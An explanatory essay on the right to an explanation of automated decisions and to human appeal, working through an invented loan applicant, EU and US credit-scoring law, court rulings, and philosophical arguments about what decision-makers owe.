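# The right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the right to appeal to a human

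## From an automated refusal to an appeal: the steps and the terms

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives two typical cases: a scoring model refuses a loan within minutes, and fraud software deactivates a driver's account. Employers, hospitals and online platforms use similar systems to filter job applicants, sort patients by urgency and moderate posts. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. If the decision goes against her, she may have two protections. One is an explanation, which is an account of how or why the decision was reached. The other is an appeal to a human, who can review the case and change the result.

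People expected appeals long before software made decisions. Douglas (2025) observes in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* that citizens of liberal democracies are used to standard procedures and appeals in education, welfare, employment and health care, because human decision-makers can be mistaken or unfair. The demand for explanations of automated decisions is newer, and many writers tie it closely to appeals. Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that some believe a right to explanation follows from the right to contest a decision. How much an explanation helps with an appeal depends on how the decision was made.

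### How software reaches a decision

A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it collects features, which are recorded facts such as income or payment history that tend to go with repayment. A developer uses the records of past borrowers to build a model, a rule that turns features into a score. The lender sets a threshold, and the software compares the score with it to produce the outcome.

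Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish three decisions that are easy to confuse. Let y be 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if she will not, x her true features, and t the threshold.

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve exactly when y = 1.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve when p(x) > t, where p(x) is the true probability that a person with features x repays.
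- The *actual* decision is to approve when m(x′) > t, where m is the lender's model, an estimate of p, and x′ is whatever the lender's file contains.

Mistakes arise when these three don't match. The file may differ from the facts. Its contents come from the applicant's form, the lender's databases, public records and court judgments. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the applicant typically knows only the entries she made herself. The errors they list include a public record that concerns a different person with the same name.

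The model may also be wrong about her. Some of the developer's choices in building it were arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number that starts a training program's random steps). Other choices would have produced models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. This disagreement is called predictive multiplicity. If half of the equally good models would approve an applicant, her refusal is partly a matter of luck.

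Even a perfect model works from a fixed list of features. A student whom a detection program accuses of cheating may have handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the program never receives. Relevant facts outside the model's inputs are overruling evidence if they would reverse the decision. Finally, setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. A higher threshold for a loan turns away more people who would have repaid, and a lower one lets in more who will default. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as an ethical choice, which the lender has to make however much data it has.

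### Ana's application

Ana, an invented applicant, asks for a loan from a lender that uses a simple scorecard:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 3 × debt ratio + 2 × months since the last missed payment

Income is in thousands of euros, the debt ratio is in per cent, and the count of months is capped at 60. The lender approves anyone who scores 400 or more.

| | Lender's file | Points | True value | Points |
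|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 300 | | 300 |
| Income | 40 | +160 | 40 | +160 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | −90 | 30 | −90 |
| Months since last missed payment | 10 | +20 | 60 | +120 |
| **Score** | | **390** | | **490** |
| **Outcome** | | Refusal | | Approval |

Ana falls ten points short, but the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else with the same name. The correct entry for Ana is 60, which would put her ninety points above the threshold. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank turns down Aisha's mortgage because it overestimated her debt-to-income ratio, perhaps through a clerical error, a faulty formula or outdated data.

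If the scorecard itself is sound, Ana's refusal is epistemically incorrect. The lender cannot easily dispute that the scorecard is sound, because it would have to cast doubt on the model it relies on. Whether the refusal is also normatively incorrect is harder to establish, because nobody can observe whether Ana would have repaid a loan she never received.

Ana's scorecard is much simpler than many models in use, which makes it easier to explain. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the decision. Douglas notes that the usual methods yield only approximations for complex models. For Ana's scorecard, the lender can be completely faithful by showing her the arithmetic, so anything she is still missing will not be due to an opaque model.

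### What a refused applicant may receive

At a minimum, Ana receives notice that the lender has refused her and possibly that software made the decision. An explanation goes further and commonly takes one of two forms. A feature attribution divides the model's output among its inputs to show how much each one counted. In Ana's case, it would list the points in the table. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have led to a different decision. On this scorecard, Ana would have reached 400 with either an income of 42,500 euros or 15 months since her last missed payment, everything else staying the same.

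A justification differs from both. It is an account of why the decision, or the use of the system, was right or acceptable. "Your file shows a missed payment ten months ago" explains the refusal quite well but doesn't justify it. Huang and Grote use the word only for the system as a whole, so in their sense a lender justifies its scorecard by showing, for example, that it predicts reliably and performs similarly across demographic groups. That assurance is useful, but a scorecard with an excellent record can still be wrong about Ana.

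If she takes the counterfactual as advice, she is pursuing recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision next time while accepting the first decision as correct. She could find another 2,500 euros of income, or wait five months, until the missed payment is 15 months old, and apply again. Either would work, but she would have had to earn more or wait because of a stranger's missed payment, and the false entry would still be in her file.

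Contesting a decision, by contrast, means arguing that it was wrong when the lender made it and that the lender should revoke it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A bank statement with no sign of the missed payment might get Ana a review. Proof that the record concerns someone else with her name should get her the loan, since the lender need only run the scorecard again.

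Researchers disagree about how hostile this encounter is. Huang and Grote call it adversarial because the applicant has to find the error, and an institution that fears a loss of trust or legal liability may prefer that she not find it. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that the two sides' interests conflict in many real disputes, but base their account on cases where they align. A lender, for example, wants customers who repay, so it has a reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she will. Ana's case has elements of both accounts. Her lender would profit from lending to her, but it does not know that its file is wrong, and finding out would take staff time.

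An appeal is a procedure for contesting a decision, consisting of a formal request that it be made again and the process that follows. The term does not specify whether a person or a machine makes the second decision. In human review, a person re-examines the decision and has both the authority and the information to change it. A review does not meet this definition if the employee can see only the figure 390, or can read the whole file but cannot change the outcome. Even a reviewer with both authority and information may simply rubber-stamp the decision, which means approving a machine's output without independent judgement, for example by checking that the sum comes to 390 and confirming the refusal.

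### Information and the power to change the result

An explanation therefore gives Ana information but not the loan. An appeal may get her the loan if someone corrects the file, even if she never learns how the scorecard works. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) begins with an applicant in almost Ana's position. Her lender tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debt-to-income ratio is high, but she cannot verify the data, test whether a change would alter the outcome or compare her treatment with that of similar people.

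Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail, and Ana could face any of them. The lender might give no reason for the refusal, which is the only one of the five problems that an explanation solves. It might cite a recent missed payment but withhold the record that would show whose payment it was. Ana might get the record but find no office that accepts complaints, or find an office whose staff follow no stated standard in deciding them. Or she might win the argument, but nobody corrects the file.

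Stewart also looked for the pattern in 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. People who had access to evidence about the system they were challenging won or obtained a substantial settlement in more than nine out of ten resolved cases, and the rate was practically the same whether the organisation had explained itself in detail, in part or not at all. People who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence lost in all four cases. These figures are weak proof because four cases are very few, one researcher did all the coding, and, as Stewart stresses, people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. Formal proceedings also differ from a complaint to a lender's customer service desk. The result is consistent with the distinction between knowing a reason and being able to test it, but it does not show that access to evidence causes success.

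An explanation can still help someone who appeals. If the lender names the missed payment, Ana will see at once that something is wrong. But the lender could also truthfully mention only her income, since a higher income would have changed the result too, and then she may never suspect the error. Her chances on appeal depend partly on which true explanation she gets.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

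The legal idea dates to December 1977, when the French parliament completed a law on computing, files and freedoms, which took effect as the law of 6 January 1978. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results someone used against them.

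Article 36 of the French law also let people demand the correction of inaccurate data. In a dispute, the organisation that held the file had the burden of proof, unless the data had been provided by the person concerned or with their agreement. Under that rule, the lender would have had to prove that the missed payment was Ana's.

Few countries followed at first; Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, mentions Portugal and Spain in the early 1990s. The idea spread through Directive 95/46/EC, a data protection law that the European Union (1995) required its member states to write into their national law. According to Bygrave, the European Commission, which drafted the directive, worried in 1990 that powerful institutions would decide about people solely on the basis of their "data shadow", and so deprive them of any influence on the outcome. Two years later it added that a computer's result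 looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. For loans, the Commission suggested that software alone could approve an applicant, but that after a negative score the lender might, for example, postpone its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The wording of the Directive did not include that suggestion. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated aspects of their personality, such as creditworthiness. It allowed an exception for contracts if the applicant got what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such as "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". The Directive put the right to know the logic involved in a different provision, Article 12, alongside the correction of inaccurate data, and so split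 up what the French law had put in one sentence.

The right in Article 15 was also weaker than it looked. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards, because it applied only if several conditions were all met. A person who successfully invoked it could make the organisation review its criteria critically, but not change them. Member states could also choose how to implement the right. Belgium prohibited the fully automated decisions covered by the article, whereas Britain's *Data Protection Act 1998* let individuals notify a company in writing that it must not make such decisions about them.

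The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive and has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the old rule on automated decisions. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes how the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions. Rijo notes that where a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. The duty to give meaningful information about the logic of the decision is still in other articles.

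A lender could thus fully meet one set of duties and neglect the other. Suppose that within seconds of refusing Ana, her lender sends her an explanation written by software. It is accurate, faithful to the scorecard and easy to follow, and it includes the missed payment that lowered her score by a hundred points. She could still have no way to appeal to a human.

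## What the law requires to be explained

Ana's lender volunteered an explanation. If it had sent only the refusal, she could have demanded one under the GDPR, but only if her case met three conditions: there was a decision about her, software alone made it, and it had legal or similarly serious effects on her. Companies and regulators have disputed these conditions in court. Lawyers also argued for years about whether the GDPR entitles anyone to an explanation.

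### The wording of the GDPR

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same wording to require an organisation to tell a person that it uses automated decision-making. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds about her. The duty covers "at least" the automated decisions that fall under Article 22.

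The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital repeats the three safeguards of Article 22(3), including human intervention and the right to contest the decision, and adds that people should be able to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

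Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They expected the GDPR to let people ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They argued that a lender can describe how its system works before it makes a decision, but can explain a particular refusal only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the lender obtains the data, before there is a refusal to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, so Wachter and her colleagues read it as requiring the same general description. They also noted that legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble.

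Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system is so different from explaining a decision. Ana's scorecard supports them, because anyone with the formula and her file can use simple arithmetic to work out why she was refused. The distinction is harder to dismiss for a model with thousands of parameters, because an applicant may learn very little about her own result from a general description of the model. The EU's highest court settled the question only in 2025.

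### When the duty applies

A loan often involves a bank that lends and a credit agency that scores the applicant, and each can say that the other made the decision. This was the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency in the case. In it, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender had turned down the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

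The CJEU rejected that defence. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result, and the German court had found that banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The CJEU's strongest argument was that OQ might otherwise get no explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain it but would generally not have the information to do so, while the agency, which knew how the score came about, would owe her no explanation.

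The court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph. The decision is automated because software calculates the score. The score therefore stays within Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal, as long as the bank relies heavily on the score. Ana's position differs because her lender does its own scoring. If an employee with real authority had reconsidered her file before the refusal, software would not have decided alone, and these rules would not entitle her to an explanation. The judgment does not specify how much the employee would have to do. This is rather awkward, because a lender that takes more care over its decisions may have to explain less.

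Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such an effect, so Ana clearly qualifies. But the person asking for an explanation must be able to point to an actual decision. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had required the credit agency to explain its logic because the score could influence what happened to him. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that an automated decision had affected him. Ana can point to her refusal, but a shopper who never sees the option to pay later may not know that there was a decision, and will find it hard to prove one.

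When a decision meets the three conditions, Article 22 also prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes the case of an Austrian who applied online to an energy supplier. The supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute, after obtaining a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the Austrian regulator found that both companies had made automated decisions. The supplier could rely on the contract exception, but KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent. The regulator prohibited KSV1870 from scoring the customer for such decisions without consent. It also found that both companies had breached their transparency duties, even though the supplier's decision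 was otherwise lawful.

### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ended the argument about whether the right exists. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

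CK won her case but still did not get her explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, found that the company had already done enough, although it had sent her nothing further since losing. CK challenged that finding before a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. The expert said this included the data it had processed, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company was also to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had refused her for bad credit.

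The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision and give their point of view, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Information that does not give them that understanding is therefore not meaningful. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument eight years earlier.

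The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so describing how the system normally works is not enough if something else produced the refusal. If CK's real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown her, the company had to explain how it arrived at the real one. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the process meets this standard. But a company cannot use a model's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The court did not say how to satisfy both demands when a short account of a complex model is bound to leave things out.

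The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If Ana's lender mentioned only her income, the judgment would still give her some protection, because the explanation must also let her understand which of her data the lender used, including her payment history. The explanation will not necessarily show her that an entry in that history is wrong, but the CJEU pointed out that Article 15 also gives her the right to see the data themselves. Ana should therefore ask for both the explanation, which would tell her that her payment history counted, and a copy of her file, which would show a payment from ten months ago wrongly recorded as missed.

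The CJEU set out a procedure for cases where a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that EU law rules out provisions like one in Austria that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. Under the procedure, the company that benefits from secrecy does not decide what is kept secret. But the applicant sees only what the regulator or court allows, and she may have to take part of the explanation on trust.

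### The ruling in practice

As the CJEU notes in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. CK's claim therefore went back to Vienna, where the court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her. Within two weeks of the ruling, the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body about the judgment.

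In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another credit agency, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that no specific scores existed for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies the complainant's scores in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. The agency also claimed trade secrecy but, despite the court's repeated requests, did not identify the secrets or hand them over for review. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation, almost six and a half years after the complaint was made in December 2018.

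In Germany, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company 492,000 euros in September 2025 for giving boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications its software had rejected, according to datenschutz notizen. A court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026).

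That article is mainly about a June 2026 decision that points the other way. A consumer wanted the statistics that a credit agency had used to calculate his score, arguing that they were data about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled that general economic statistics do not become someone's personal data merely because an agency uses them to score him. It left open whether the agency must disclose them as part of the logic of the decision. By the same reasoning, Ana's lender could argue that the four points it awards per thousand euros of income are not data about her, but it would still have to explain how it reached 390.

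### The Dutch regulator's draft

Neither the GDPR nor the CJEU describes what a good explanation looks like on the page. The Dutch data protection authority tried to do so in draft guidelines of 21 April 2026, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. The draft distinguishes a general explanation, which every applicant should get, from an individual one, which the organisation should provide on request. This resembles the distinction that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew, except that the regulator expects organisations to give both. Ana's lender might fulfil the two duties like this:

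| | General explanation | Individual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | Usually before the decision, for example on the application form | Usually after the decision, when Ana asks for it |
| **Data** | Income, debt ratio and payment history | 40,000 euros, 30 per cent, 10 months |
| **Weighting** | How much each factor counts overall | +160, −90 and +20 points |
| **Result** | How the lender uses the score | 390 points, where approval requires 400 |

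For more complex models, the regulator discusses two techniques: stating which factors played an important role, and showing how the data would have to change for a different outcome. It warns that organisations may need to add further information to either. It recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The first layer gives the decision, the data that mattered most and the person's rights, and she can click through to an individual account of the decision. In its draft, the regulator also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" unclear. For example, if a lender writes "your payment history may have affected the outcome", Ana still doesn't know whether it did.

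Organisations can limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system, but a general worry about either is not enough. They must identify the interest they are protecting, find a way to explain what the algorithm does even if they cannot disclose the algorithm itself, and tell the person that something has been left out and why.

The draft would help Ana considerably, since the individual explanation would show her the false entry. But she would have to ask for it, and someone who trusts the refusal has little reason to ask. The draft is also not a settled statement of the law. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. That month, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was still developing the guidance and planned to publish it later in the year, according to its workshop announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Even a final version would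 set out one national regulator's reading of the GDPR, and the courts could reject it.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice, whereas the GDPR's rules apply only when software decides alone. Article 86 therefore covers a lender that has no duty to explain under the GDPR because an employee carefully reconsidered the file.

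In other respects, Article 86 is narrower. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, which sets out high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. The system must also count as AI under the Act's definition. If the lender's staff had made up the weights in Ana's scorecard, the Act would probably not cover it, whereas the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

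The affected person can then require clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right to an explanation of the system's role is new. It is useful where people and software share the work, because the explanation should show whether the employee weighed the case or followed the score. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that buys its scores may have to explain a calculation that another company performed, a problem that troubled the CJEU in *SCHUFA*. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Loan applicants are already covered by the GDPR and now by the revised Consumer Credit Directive, so the article probably matters more to people who apply for jobs or benefits.

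It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the date as 2 August 2026, in line with the original Act. Amendments in 2026 then postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so read literally, it appears to have kept its original date. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk were among those postponed, and a company could argue that until they apply, it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant can safely count on the right only from December 2027.

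### The American rule on credit refusals

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. It applies to every refusal, whether a person, software or both made the decision. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

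Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for an adverse credit decision. A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a notice that said only "You scored 390 and needed 400" would break the rule. The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them.

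The commentary also suggests how to select the reasons. One method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 160 points for income, −100 for debt and 45 for payment history. Ana matches them on income and does ten points better on debt, but she is 25 points behind on payment history, so her notice would give payment history as the reason. She would know at once that something was wrong. A counterfactual about her income could have met the CJEU's suggestion without giving her that clue. If the entry came from a credit bureau's report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

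Complex models make it harder to find the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form. For example, if a model marked an applicant down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

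The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted an existing duty. The Act, the regulation and the commentary on accurate reasons remain, and none of them exempts complex models. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone still cannot truthfully state the principal reason. But it now has less cause to expect the bureau to pursue it, and it can more easily argue that a vague phrase from the sample form is enough.

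American applicants thus have a broader right to reasons than Europeans, and they do not have to prove that a machine made the decision. But the reasons serve a different purpose. The CJEU derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest the decision. Regulation B requires a lender to tell Ana why it refused her, but not to reconsider if she shows that the reason is false.

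## Why a person might be owed an explanation

European and American law leave open whether a lender would owe Ana an explanation if no statute required one, and philosophers disagree about it. Their answers affect what she should receive, because an explanation that helps her plan her next application may be useless for disputing the last one.

### Informed self-advocacy

Much of the debate responds to Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right limits what decision-makers may do, and that the limit has to be worth its cost. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

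1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they deal with powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
3. Opaque software and opaque bureaucracy threaten that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
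5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. The first is influencing the rules, which Ana could do by responding to a public consultation on credit scoring. The second is planning around the rules, which she could do by paying her bills on time because she knows lenders look at payment history. The third is holding the lender to account when it misapplies its rules to her. Planning depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to spend five years building a good record if nobody will correct a false entry in it.

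The hardest premise to defend is that people need explanations, and not just evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh tests it on a real case. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but nobody had complained about his behaviour in the jobs he had held since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, arguing that the companies' use of the tests was discriminatory.

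A remark from a friend was enough for Behm to start a formal complaint, without an explanation from any employer. A sceptic could therefore say that people need only evidence, which is easier to provide. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position who didn't have a lawyer for a father would hear "red" and do nothing, because laypeople often can't tell what is wrong with using a particular feature. Similarly, an applicant who is turned down for a job over her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To object, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. This is a modest form of justification, since it has to state the reasons but need not convince everyone.

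Her reply shows that a bare test result is often too little, but not that an explanation would have been enough. Kyle had a lawyer in the family. Without one, an applicant who knew exactly why the employer used the test might still not realise that it could break disability law. Vredenburgh also accepts that discrimination may be a special case, and she does not claim that employers owe explanations for most of their decisions.

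### Rules, advisers and the cost of explaining

Vredenburgh partly answers this problem when she discusses the drawbacks of explanations. A short explanation of a complex model may omit what mattered, most people will not follow a complete one, and tailoring an explanation to each person is expensive. She therefore asks for a general description of the rules, along with experts who help people understand and use it for free. She models these experts on welfare caseworkers. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer call anyone to find out which document or signature was missing. An adviser also sees many cases, and could notice that employers were turning away many applicants like Kyle.

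People can sometimes find mistakes in their own cases if they know the general rule behind the decisions. Australia's Robodebt system, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits in the other six, when she earned nothing. The system would calculate her income as 1,000 dollars every fortnight and send her a notice to repay some of the benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an individual explanation of their notices.

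Ana could do something similar if the lender published its scorecard. She could calculate that five years without a missed payment should have given her 490 points, and conclude that something in her file was wrong. A vaguer statement that "payment history counts" would help her much less. For Vredenburgh, how general the description may be depends on the stakes. If a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would prohibit procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

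### What the powerful owe the public

Vredenburgh begins with the needs of the decision subject. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, begins with the power of those who decide:

1. Good results are generally not enough to make the use of power permissible. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to act.
2. They meet these standards only if members of the political community can find out whether they do.
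3. When the powerful use software, the community cannot find out unless they can explain how it decides.
4. Therefore they must be able to explain it to any reasonably competent citizen.

Lazar supports the premise about publicity with a thought experiment. A town appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. One constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. He can't show that anyone appointed him, and Lazar doubts that the order gives her any reason to obey. The town has failed to give the constable authority because it acted in secret.

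On this view, decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the community, so explaining the whole system can be enough if they could also explain individual decisions on request. The public should learn what rules and data the system uses, and whether equally accurate models would have treated particular people very differently. An explanation of a single refusal would normally leave out this last issue, known as predictive multiplicity.

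Citizens could be satisfied with the lender's scorecard while Ana's file stayed wrong. Lazar does think proper procedure includes letting a person see the evidence and reasons for an adverse decision and mount a defence. That would help Ana as an individual, but the duty to the public may not. It is also debatable whether a private lender needs the public's authorisation. Lazar exempts decisions that are entirely a person's own to make, such as some gifts, and a lender might argue that lending its own money is one of them.

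In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is also concerned with public scrutiny, but of governments. She argues that counterfactual explanations and technical transparency promise to empower individuals but create new relationships of dependence among citizens, officials and AI experts. Vredenburgh's free advisers would not remove that dependence, but they would work for the person who depends on them.

### What a decision-maker owes the person

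Huang and Grote note that some philosophers look for a justification more basic than self-advocacy. In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), Grant, Behrends and Basl propose that decision-makers have duties of consideration, which require them to learn what matters in a person's case and decide on that basis. A lender that cannot tell what its model responds to may breach this duty even if the model is accurate.

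Vredenburgh gives the example of IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city dismissed some teachers partly because of its results. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". If officials had never properly considered the teachers' work, explaining the dismissals afterwards would not have corrected that failure.

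Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) is more specific about what the person should be told. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision, so the lender could not simply show that its scorecard works well overall. It would have to cite the missed payment, which Ana could then deny.

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) base the right on agency, by which they mean a person's capacity to deliberate about important matters in her life. They argue that people have a right to an explanation whenever a decision they do not understand, made by a person or a machine, significantly affects that capacity. Many medical decisions would qualify. EU law gives CK a right to an explanation of why she was refused a phone contract for ten euros a month, but that refusal probably would not qualify on this account.

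### Whether software can supply the explanation

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2024) starts from the point that a good reason for wanting explanations does not establish a right to them if they are very hard to provide. She proposes that a satisfactory explanation identifies a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way, in a form that suits the purpose of the person asking. Someone who asks an engineer about a car theft may want to know how the glass broke, while someone who asks a friend who stole the car wants to know the motive.

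Ana's income counts as a difference-maker, but being told this helps her only if she wants to reapply, not if she wants to find a mistake. Taylor believes that people often want an explanation to include reasons, and that these may be impossible to extract from an opaque system. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. Her doubts apply less to a scorecard as simple as Ana's.

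*The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) criticizes a common way of explaining decisions made by complex models. After the decision, a simpler model is built that reproduces the result for a particular applicant, and the reasons are taken from this simpler model. Babic and Cohen object that such explanations are not unique and may not give the actual reasons for the decision, so people can't safely use them to plan or to judge whether anyone deserves blame. They prefer models simple enough to understand directly, and accept that this sometimes means losing accuracy.

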